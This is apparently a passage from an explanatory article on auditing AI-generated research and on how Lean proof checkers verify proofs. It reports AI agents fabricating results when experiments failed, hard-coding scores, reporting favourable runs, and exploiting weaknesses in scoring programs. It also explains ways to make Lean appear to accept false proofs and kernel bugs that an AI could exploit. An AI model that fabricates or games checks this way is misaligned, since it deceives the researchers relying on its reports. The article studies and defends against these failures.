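Gaps in these records can matter more than visible contradictions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited three existing AI research systems and their own system, XCIENTIST, on three machine-learning tasks. They checked whether a cited source supported the idea, whether the code that ran was the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. Across the three existing systems combined, they found 14 mismatches in 344 checks, but in half the checks (172) the records were too incomplete to decide. XCIENTIST, which keeps failed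 checks and repairs in its run record, had three mismatches and 26 undecided checks out of 362. The comparison is weak evidence about which system does better research, because it comes from XCIENTIST's developers and each system made its own claims, but it is stronger evidence that much of the output of such systems cannot be audited from the files they leave.

### A package for a whole research session

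*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a partial solution to this problem, the ".science" package. The package is a compressed archive of one research session in software from AIPOCH, a company in Singapore. It contains the conversation, the code runs, every recorded version of each result and any reviews. It also includes an RO-Crate description and an inventory with a checksum for each file. Researchers can leave out some files, but the package then lists what is missing. Recipients can read the imported session without changing it and continue the work in a separate copy.

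The format is partly meant to stop a check on one version of a result from counting as a check on the next. To test this, the developers used five points on the line y = 2x + 1, whose y values have a mean of 7. They deliberately gave the mean as 8 in the first version. A review in the software found the error, and the system corrected it. The developers then made a third version without a review. They also planned a statistical test that they never ran.

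The developers exported the session twice, once complete and once without an unused note, and imported both packages into new projects. All 138 fields they compared in each export matched the original records, as did all 146 comparisons for each import. The failed review was still attached to the first version, the third version still had no review, and no record suggested that the planned test had taken place. In a separate example about clinical trials for a brain cancer, they re-ran a saved script on saved data and reproduced two tables byte for byte.

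The export and import worked for the session tested, but these results do not show that the format helps anyone, because no independent recipient took part and both imports used the same installation of the software. An ordinary folder with good documentation also contained the answers to all seven questions the developers asked about the session. Neither the test session nor the cancer example contained formal links from input files to results, so a reader had to work out from the code which data produced which number.

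### Limits of the record

A hash can show that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not that the file's contents were correct. The table that omits 100 patients and the page that reports 12.4 days both have valid hashes.

A log is weak evidence if the system it describes can edit it. An AI system that can write to the folder containing its own log could delete the record of a failed run, or overwrite it by accident while tidying up. A separate program should therefore keep the log where the system cannot change it. Suitable tools already exist for software. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, point to in-toto, which records signed statements about the steps in building a program, and to SCITT, a design for registers that let people add signed statements but not remove them. A signature shows who made a statement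 and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. An outside log also misses anything the system does through a route the logging program does not cover.

A language model used in research may become unavailable. A review by Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) separates two uses of such models. If a model wrote the script that averages recovery times, others can run the script after the provider has withdrawn the model. If the model instead read 1,000 doctors' notes and decided when each patient had recovered, a full re-run needs that same model. Saving its 1,000 answers lets others repeat only the later calculations. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose files they can download and archive, although they then need to preserve the software and perhaps the hardware to run it.

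Tiltack and colleagues address a further problem, in which every part of the record is authentic but the parts refer to different versions of a claim. Suppose an editor approves the sentence "900 patients took 12.4 days on average to recover", and somebody later changes 900 to 1,000. The data, the run and the approval are all still genuine, but they belong to the earlier sentence. Their proposal, a *falsifiable publication record*, sets six conditions for publishing a particular version:

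1. The evidence belongs to this version of the claim.
2. The record identifies the runs and files behind it.
3. It discloses what the authors measured and what they did not.
4. A person has approved this exact version.
5. The page that readers see matches the approved version.
6. Later challenges and corrections stay attached to it.

Each check produces a proof that the condition holds, a specific counterexample, or a statement of what nobody can verify. The rules allow publication only if all six conditions hold. The software then issues a single-use permit for that version only, so changing 900 to 1,000 would require a new approval. The record is called falsifiable because an outsider can point to the condition that fails. The scientific claim itself may still be untestable or false.

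So far, the evidence concerns the logic of the rules. Tiltack and colleagues used computer models to explore 110,764 distinct states the process could reach and found no violation. When they weakened the rules in 76 ways, the models exposed each fault, as expected. No outside group has yet built the system from its specification, and nobody has tried it in real publishing.

Even a complete record can contain wrong judgements. Tiltack and colleagues cite a separate study in which an automated checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers that the study had labelled as unsupported. A falsifiable publication record would link each of those approvals to the right text without making the approvals correct.

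## What a re-run shows when the numbers match or differ

Once the code, data and settings are on record, another researcher can repeat an analysis and compare the new number with the published one. This comparison needs a rule for how close the two numbers must be to count as a match.

### How close is close enough

Suppose a machine-learning paper reports an accuracy of 81.4% and a re-run gives 80.9%. The re-run fails if the rule is *exact match*, but passes if the rule is a *tolerance* of 1% of the reported value, because the 0.5-point gap is within the 0.8 points allowed. A third rule compares the gap with the *spread* of results across random seeds.

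Exact match suits calculations that involve no chance. If the average recovery time of the same 900 patients changes from 12.4 to 12.5 days, something in the data or the code has changed. A tolerance is easy to apply, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice can matter. In the study by Gay and colleagues, counting approximate matches as well as precise ones raised the reproduction rate by about 20 percentage points.

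Training a machine-learning model does involve chance, because the model usually starts from random values and sees its training examples in random order. Suppose that runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The variances of two independent runs add up, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

The 0.5-point gap is about 0.9 of this standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, two runs of identical code will differ by at least 0.5 points about 38% of the time. The re-run therefore reproduces the result.

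Re-running the code with the author's seed may reproduce 81.4 exactly. That is good evidence that the reviewer has the same code and settings, but it doesn't show how much the result varies between seeds. The author's seed could have given an unusually good result. A reviewer with enough time and compute should run the author's seed first and then several new ones.

Even the same seed doesn't always give the same digits. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between processor models or even between runs. Training can magnify these differences.

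A large spread makes a result easier to reproduce but makes a match less informative. If the standard deviation were 3 points, a re-run at 77.0 would be about as compatible with 81.4 as a re-run at 80.8 is with a standard deviation of 0.4.

### A reproducible number with an unsupported gain

Suppose the baseline in the same paper scored 80.8%, so the authors claim a gain of 0.6 points. They ran each system once, and the baseline's results vary as much as the new method's. The difference again has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, only slightly less than the gain. If the two systems were equally good, the new one would still score at least 0.6 points higher in about one comparison in seven. Even if a re-run reproduces both scores, there may be little support for the claim that the new method is better.

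More runs would help. With n runs of each system, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(2/n). Four runs of each reduce it to 0.28, so a gain of 0.6 is more than two standard deviations.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the spread, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate. After five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The calculation also treats all runs as independent. If both systems use the same seeds and see the data in the same order, their scores may rise and fall together, and the difference between them will then vary less than calculated. Readers can check for this if the scores for every seed are published.

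### Numbers that no experiment produced

All of this assumes that an experiment produced the reported number. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on research topics from machine-learning workshops. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted ten of the tasks using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data.

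The execution logs show that when an error or a missing library kept the agent from running an experiment, it fabricated plausible results, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to. Human reviewers noticed some cases from the text alone. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. An AI reviewer that could also read the code and logs found more. Ten tasks with an early 2025 model are not enough to estimate how common the behaviour is today.

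Some answers from more recent models also report calculations that were never run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched answers from eight model configurations for telltale wording. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that ten of them falsely reported a completed run. Ten is a minimum, because the search would have missed any false report that was worded differently.

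Hui Chen, the first author of MLR-Bench, later led a larger audit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, describe a program that checks the numbers in a paper against its code in four stages:

1. A coding agent extracts every numerical result from the tables and the results section, and every figure, as a separate claim.
2. The agent reads the code, data files and logs, looking for support or a contradiction. This settles some claims.
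3. For the others, it runs the relevant code.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

FabScore's verdicts are "verified", "no code files", "insufficient evidence" and three kinds of fabrication. *Data fabrication* means the code uses different data from those the paper describes. *Experiment fabrication* means the code follows a different procedure from the one described. *Result fabrication* means the reported number conflicts with the logs or the re-run. If more than one kind applies, FabScore records the one that comes first in this order. "Fabrication" is broader here than in ordinary use because it includes honest bugs and wrong formulas.

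Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers with 6,978 claims. AI Scientist is a research system from 2024, and MLR-Agent is the simple agent built for MLR-Bench. FARS is a 2026 system that divides the work among several AI agents. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, although people also contributed.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Undecided | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
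|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

(The text of the paper names MLR-Agent as the source with the highest rate of fabricated claims, but its chart gives a higher one for the rejected submissions.)

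The accepted submissions look much better than the rejected ones partly because FabScore could not decide most of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it did decide, 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected papers were fabricated. The low rate for FARS is encouraging. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and more elaborate design may explain it, and that AI Scientist benefited from fixed datasets and code templates. The sources also differ in their research topics, so the table cannot separate these explanations. *FARS* (2026) describes pairing expert reviews with the developers' own audit of each paper against its files, rather than relying on automated reviewers.

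An ordinary re-run would have missed many of these problems. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 1,174 were experiment fabrications, and in 44.6% of those the code used simulated or hard-coded values instead of running part of the experiment. One Agents4Science submission reported that 85.5 ± 4.5% of attempts reached the goal. But its script set the success rate to 0.85 and added random noise, so every re-run will give a number near 85%, with a believable spread across seeds.

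A conflict with a re-run was the stated reason for judging only about 21 claims fabricated. About 177 conflicted with logs or result files that the AI system itself had saved. For example, one FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file gave 2.2. For AI-written papers, reading the code and logs may therefore reveal more than running the code.

The fabrications that FabScore flags are usually real. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 it flagged using Claude Code (98.6%). The experts did not look for fabrications it had missed, but a second test suggests there were many. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on the same papers with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex produced more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 findings, nearly twice as many as for Claude Code. Assuming the two agents divided the papers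 into roughly the same claims, Claude Code found at most slightly more than half of the fabrications. The table is based on Claude Code's results, so the true rates are probably higher.

Reviewers who work mainly from the text find even fewer. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims that FabScore found in the conference's papers.

### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

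Researchers at Google built an audit that combines a re-run with three other checks. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, start from the principle that every claim must lead, through a recorded chain of evidence, to its source. As Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, explain, the chain has to exist and it also has to support the claim. The audit makes four checks:

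- **Score verification.** A language model finds the main score in the paper. A program then re-runs the submitted solution with the official scoring program and compares the results.
- **Specification violation.** Five language-model judges read the code to see whether it breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. The majority decides.
- **Reference verification.** A program looks up every reference in scholarly databases, and a language model examines near-matches.
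- **Method–code alignment.** Language-model judges compare the method section with the code. Omitted details are acceptable, but a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

The team applied the audit to five AI research systems, including its own, ScientistOne. All five used the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers.

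| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

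The score column covers only four of the five problems. Meng and colleagues left out the fifth because its score depends partly on how fast the solution runs, which varies with the hardware.

DeepScientist's results show why the audit needs more than one check. Its scores nearly always matched, but only a third of its method sections described the code. AutoResearchClaw produced a clear example of this problem in a paper on scheduling database transactions. The paper reported a score of 3,311, while the re-runs averaged 3,214, about 3% lower and just outside the tolerance. It described a fast approximation for estimating costs, but the code instead ran the full simulation at every step. If the scores had been slightly closer, the paper would have passed score verification despite this mismatch.

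For the tolerance, Meng and colleagues ran the scoring program five times and accepted a relative gap of up to

max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|),

where σ is the standard deviation of the five scores and s̄ is their average. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and an average of 80.9, the limit is about 1.5%, or 1.2 points. The reported 81.4 passes easily. But the limit is twice the claimed gain of 0.6, so the score would also have passed if the method had been no better than the baseline. Even without any noise, the 1% minimum would allow a gap of 0.8 points. The rule can expose a badly wrong score, but a small improvement needs a separate test.

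The table's comparison somewhat favors ScientistOne, because its developers also designed the audit and had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. AI Scientist v2 needed the most changes. Most of its rule violations occurred because its way of working didn't suit these tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rules or methods.

The judges also missed at least one violation by ScientistOne. On a task about arranging tables of data, three systems each produced a solution that raised the score by moving values between columns, which the scoring program did not detect. A majority of the judges flagged AI-Researcher's solution, but only two of five flagged DeepScientist's and one of five flagged ScientistOne's. ScientistOne's official count therefore remained zero. People reviewed the papers that the judges had flagged, which removes false alarms but does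 not recover violations that most judges missed.

None of the four checks covers the conclusions that authors draw from their scores, and *ScientistOne* itself draws a wrong one. It states that all five systems matched or beat human experts on every task, but its table shows that AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher did worse on the cloud-transfer task. Their costs were 690 and 734, compared with 626 for the human solution.

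ScientistOne also checks its own numbers while it writes. It links each sentence containing a number to a line in the experiment log, and a program compares the two. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 (98.1%) matched, and most of the failures were false alarms, such as when the program treated a memory size as a result. But the program allows a difference of 5%, so a reported 81.4 would match a logged 78.

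### AI agents as reproducers of published work

AI agents can also reproduce research that people have published. The main test of this ability is CORE-Bench. In its hardest version, an agent receives a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs the code, and answers questions about the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51.1% accuracy on 45 papers with agent software designed for CORE-Bench, and 35.6% with general-purpose software.

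By June 2026 the test had become too easy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, and 97.4% for each of the next four. These percentages are consistent with a set of 39 tasks, where 97.4% means one failure. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 91%.

Part of the improvement came from fixing the test. The newer scores are for a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which the researchers made after reading agents' logs and finding faulty tasks. On the older version, one agent came close to a perfect score only after someone corrected grading errors by hand, so some apparent failures to reproduce a paper were mistakes in the answer key.

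A perfect score on CORE-Bench doesn't mean that agents can reproduce most published research. Agents in this test start with the code, but skill at running code doesn't help when the data are missing. Missing data kept Gay and colleagues from attempting most of their reproductions. Agents also do worse when they have to fill gaps in a paper's description, as in the trial by Liu and colleagues.

IFP, an American think tank, has proposed that AI agents re-run the computations in every paper at the time of publication. Each part of an analysis would receive a green badge for full agreement with the paper, amber for a minor difference, or red for a serious error or gap. The colours would need careful definitions, because if full agreement meant identical digits, the re-run at 80.9 would get an amber badge for ordinary seed noise, while the script with the built-in success rate of 0.85 could get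 a green one. The proposal includes a separate agent to look for coding errors, which would have to catch such scripts.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A re-run can fail for innocent reasons. Meng and colleagues examined 22 confirmed score errors, including some on the problem that the table leaves out. In 13 cases, the re-run gave a different value for the same measure. In four, the system had reported a score from a different experiment, and in two it had used a different measure. Two papers contained no readable score, and one solution could not be re-run in the available time.

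Nine of the 13 differing values were within 5% of the re-run. Seed noise could explain gaps this small, but in all nine papers the reported score was better than the re-run's. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The systems may have reported their best-scoring runs.

The most useful way to find a cause is to change one thing at a time and see whether the gap disappears.

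| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Seed noise | Run several new seeds and compare the gap with their spread |
| Changed library | Keep the seed and machine fixed, and run the old and new versions |
| Hardware | Run the same container and seed on both types of machine |
| Underspecified method | Vary the settings that the paper omits, or ask the authors |
| Score from another run | Search the logs for the printed number |
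| Invented result | Trace the number back through the code to the data |

It makes sense to search the logs first, because this takes little effort. In one AI Scientist v2 paper, the submitted solution scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. Meng and colleagues found that the higher number was a real result from a different version of the code. It was in the record of an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect.

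Another AI Scientist v2 paper reported 26.26 where the re-run gave 22.34. The difference came from a hidden setting rather than an inflated score. The code adjusted its own parameters only when a certain switch was off, and the re-run had it on. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions crashed because they depended on helper files missing from the submission.

Underspecified methods are harder to diagnose. If a paper omits the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, a reviewer can try several values until one gives the reported 81.4. But with enough settings to vary, some combination will probably come close to almost any number, so the authors' original settings file is much better evidence than a match found this way.

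A language model can speed up this investigation, but it can also misread a log. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes CrossAudit, a program in which the model points to the evidence and ordinary code checks it. A number without a source line or an input file that does not exist fails the check, regardless of the model's judgment.

A reviewer needs evidence that contradicts a result, such as a hard-coded score, to call it invented, and missing files are not enough. FabScore gives an "undecided" verdict when the code is absent. Wang and colleagues, whose audit of AI research systems found many incomplete records, instead add confirmed mismatches and undecidable claims together in their headline measure. For one system, InternAgent-1.5, they checked 38 claims about whether the code that ran matched the method described. They confirmed no mismatches but could not decide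 33 of the claims, which gives a combined rate of 87%. A reader who saw only that figure could easily mistake it for the rate of false claims.

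## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, and it applies the same rules to a proof of three lines and to one of 17 million. Each step either follows or does not, so the check needs no tolerance, unlike a repeated experiment, where seeds and hardware can change the numerical results.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

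Most programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and lists, and report an error when a program uses a list where it needs a number. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a *term*, or piece of data, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

In the following example, p and q stand for any two statements. The theorem is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

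```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces p and q ("Prop" is short for "proposition"). The second line is the statement, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The third line is the proof, which relies on two conventions. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean can therefore check the third line as follows:

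1. The function takes an input h of type p ∧ q.
2. The first half of h, written h.1, has type p, and the second half, h.2, has type q.
3. The pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ therefore has type q ∧ p.
4. The whole function has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which is the statement in the second line.

If the author had forgotten to swap the halves and written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the pair would have type p ∧ q. Lean would report a type mismatch and would not add the theorem.

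Few people write long proofs this way. They usually write *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns these into a term. In his slides, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses a simplifying tactic to try to prove the false statement that reversing the list [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]. The tactic carries out the reversal, reduces the statement to "False" and can't continue, so Lean reports an unsolved goal.

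Tactics can be complicated programs, and some have bugs. The Lean reference manual explains why these bugs do not affect *soundness*, the property that Lean never accepts a proof of a false statement. Every tactic has to produce a term, which the kernel then checks without relying on the tactic.

### Why the author can be an AI

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the proof term and the statement, so readers need not trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI system can generate 1,000 candidate proofs and keep the one that passes. The 999 failures don't weaken that proof, although keeping only the successful attempt would be a serious fault in a statistical analysis.

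Companies already rely on this kind of checking. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes software that translates working cryptographic code into Lean, where two AI systems write the proofs that the code is correct. The paper concludes that AI output "cannot compromise soundness", since the kernel checks every proof. This assumes the kernel is correct, and two months later researchers found several bugs in it.

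Most false claims of a Lean proof need no such bug, however. Usually the kernel never checked the theorem that the author announced.

### Five guidelines for a claimed proof

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* sets out what a claimed proof must satisfy before others should believe it:

1. **The code belongs to a repository.** A Lean project includes files that pin the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, since Lean changes every month.
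2. **The repository compiles.** The command `lake build` must finish without errors.
3. **The build includes the proof.** By default, Lean compiles the files that the project's main file imports, directly or through other files. If nothing imports the file with the proof, the build can succeed although Lean never read it.
4. **The proof uses only the standard axioms.** The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem.
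5. **The theorem is the one that the author claims to have proved.**

Lean has three standard axioms, and most mathematicians use all three without comment. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as a single object. `Classical.choice` lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, even if they have no rule for picking one.

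The fourth and fifth guidelines deal with code that compiles but proves nothing. Here are three ways to make it look as if Lean had accepted that 2 + 2 = 5:

```
theorem skipped : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry

axiom wish : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem assumed : 2 + 2 = 5 := wish

def named : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

All of this compiles. The first theorem uses `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author leave a proof for later, and Lean only gives a warning. The second adds the false statement as an axiom, `wish`, and then cites it. Both show up in the axiom report, which lists `sorryAx` for the first theorem and `wish` for the second.

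The last line is harder to catch. It names the statement without asserting it, so Lean requires no proof and the axiom report is empty. A reader who finds a definition called `TheRiemannHypothesis` in a project that compiles could easily mistake it for a theorem. Someone has to read the code to see that the line begins with `def`, not `theorem`.

In 2025 a contributor to the Lean community forum ran into these problems with a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. After criticism, the contributor conceded that the first version was more of a sketch than a finished formalisation, and announced a rebuilt one. The new version reportedly compiled cleanly with a fixed version of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contained no `sorry` or added axioms, and was now a proof, "not just a def".

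By that description, the new version met the first four guidelines. But the contributor also described the result as a biconditional, a theorem of the form "the hypothesis is true if and only if X is true". A correct proof of such a theorem can still leave the hypothesis open, because someone also has to prove X.

The fifth guideline is easier to meet for several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib contains formal statements of them that its maintainers have compared with the usual mathematical statements. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, under the guidelines, a Lean expert should make this comparison, since a mistranslated statement can have a valid proof.

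### Bugs, compiled code and hostile files

A project that follows all five guidelines still depends on the software that checked it. The most serious risk is a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few such bugs over many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Joachim Breitner works at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean.

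The first fix of that summer came on 22 July. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to make the kernel accept a proof of "False". Any statement follows from a false one, so this could have been used to "prove" any theorem. The trick worked only for a program running in the same process as the kernel, where a hostile program already had simpler ways to cheat.

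The second case attracted more attention. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, always leads to 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean, which contained no `sorry` and passed the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the error to how the kernel checked types that contain one another, like a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. If the original type had a parameter that none of its members used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. The false proof had an invalid term in that parameter's place.

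Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. The developers proposed a fix within an hour. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Lean's August release notes list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five also misled people who checked proofs by the method Lean's developers recommend.

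An AI system that cannot find a real proof might exploit such a bug on its own. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try this without instructions to do so. But a system could do it without intending to cheat. If it searches for anything that the kernel accepts, a bug may be easier to find than a proof.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, beside which Lean's editor displays the same check marks as for a correct one. This happened because a function that extracts part of a text mishandled extremely large positions. The bug affected every stable version up to Lean 4.33.1.

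Some proofs depend on long calculations. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel can do the calculation itself. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation into machine code, which can be far faster, and adds the result as an axiom, so readers must also trust the compiler. The axiom report shows when a proof has used `native_decide`. Before Lean 4.29, the report listed general axioms such as `Lean.trustCompiler`, while newer versions create axioms named after the theorem that uses them. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a commercial checking tool, warns users not to accept every axiom whose name fits this pattern, since an attacker could give a false axiom a matching name.

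A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, which is how users add their own tactics. A hostile author could use such a program to insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The axiom report runs in the same process, so it may be wrong too. After the Collatz case, some users suggested restricting these programs. De Moura argues that this would not help, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in a separate process.

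### Checking a proof outside Lean

The simplest protection against hostile code is to separate it from the proof. A program called `lean4export` writes all the definitions, statements and proof terms into a data file that contains nothing to run. A checker on another computer can read this file without opening the author's code.

A weaker method sends each compiled Lean file through the kernel again. According to the Lean manual, this catches programs that bypassed the kernel the first time. But the tool relies on the compiled files having a valid structure, so an attacker could still defeat it with a malformed file.

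Other kernels can also check an inert export. The main alternative, nanoda, is a separate program that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, whereas the official kernel is written in C++. To pass both, a false proof has to exploit a bug in each. Kumar's disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. That copy examined the term that the official kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. nanoda already had a fix for that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

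A second kernel is less useful if its author followed the first one closely. Mario Carneiro's 2024 paper *Lean4Lean* presented a checker written in Lean itself, which took 20% to 50% longer than the official one. Carneiro's checker had the same Collatz bug because its code for these types was translated from the official code.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the Collatz fix, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He prefers a design from the 1970s in which only the kernel's own rules can create a theorem, so the program doesn't need to store huge proof terms.

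De Moura's account, published two days later, gives a partial answer. It reports that nanoda caught all the other mistakes Selsam found, though these came from a deliberate search for faults, not from a proof that someone had offered as genuine. De Moura also says that a main advantage of stored proofs is that a separate process can recheck them. Without a stored proof, an outsider would have to rerun the author's code to confirm the result.

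Another approach is to prove that the checker itself is sound. By October 2026, Lean came with two kernels that had such proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the first kernel, con-leche, and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets every Lean type as a set, every term of that type as a member of the set, and "False" as the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of "False", the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

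Breitner had first tried a more direct checker that justifies every step in set theory while it runs. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Because con-leche's proof covers the whole algorithm in advance, con-leche doesn't need this bookkeeping. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly. Lean's compiler could also introduce a fault when it turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

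| Kernel | Language | What its developers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | No proof of soundness |
| nanoda | Rust | No proof of soundness |
| lean4lean | Lean | Parts of the kernel are correct; the full proof was unfinished in October 2026 |
| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm |

In December 2026 Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI system had finished the theory behind lean4lean, but nobody had published it. Since Lean 4.35, users have been able to export and recheck a project with one command, `lake check`. In its strictest mode, the command runs all five kernels in the table.

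### Matching the theorem to a fixed statement

None of these kernels can check whether the author proved the right theorem. Rute (2025) asked on the Lean forum for a tool that would compare a proved theorem with a reference statement and trace the axioms its proof relies on. He was willing to let the tool reject some valid proofs as long as it never accepted a bad one.

Lean's developers now recommend a tool called *comparator*. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file that contains the statement, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. The author's "solution" file contains the proof. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit.

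The comparator checks that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that a kernel accepts it. It also has to compare the definitions behind the statements, because Lean lets users redefine the natural numbers or the plus sign, so "2 + 2 = 5" could be true in the solution under a different meaning of "+". An earlier tool on Reservoir, SafeVerify, also checks a submission against a fixed target. The organisers of PutnamBench, a test of AI systems on competition mathematics, have used it for some entries on their public ranking.

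One participant in a Lean community discussion argued that challenge files should import only Mathlib, so that everyone knows the target and nobody has to read the author's own definitions. The comparator was exposed to the Collatz bug (Lean 2026, July release notes) because it used the official kernel. Its public website now also runs nanoda by default.

### The Riemann hypothesis check

These tools faced their largest public test in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a real number s greater than 1, this function is the sum

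ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no ordinary mathematical paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and Alpöge began the main work only on 6 October. The library is about 35 times as long as the formal Kepler proof, which took 20 years.

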